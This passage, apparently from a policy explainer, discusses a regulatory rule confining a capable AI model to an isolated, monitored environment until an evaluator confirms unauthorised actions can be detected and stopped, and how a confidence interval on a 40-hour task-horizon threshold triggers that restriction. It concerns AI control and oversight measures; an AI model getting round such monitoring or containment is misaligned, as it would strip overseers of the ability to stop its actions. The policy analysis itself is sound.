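| What follows | The company may use the model only in an isolated, monitored environment until the evaluator confirms that it can detect and stop unauthorised actions |

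The confidence interval defines "cannot rule out" numerically. A model with an estimated horizon of 30 hours would meet the threshold if its interval ran from 15 to 60 hours, but not if it ran from 25 to 36. Imprecise tests would make the restrictions more likely, so a developer confident that its model was below the threshold would have a reason to pay for more precise ones.

Anyone who sets such a threshold at 40 hours also needs evidence that models become harder to control at about that level. A precise number makes the rule easier to enforce, but that doesn't help if the number is wrong.
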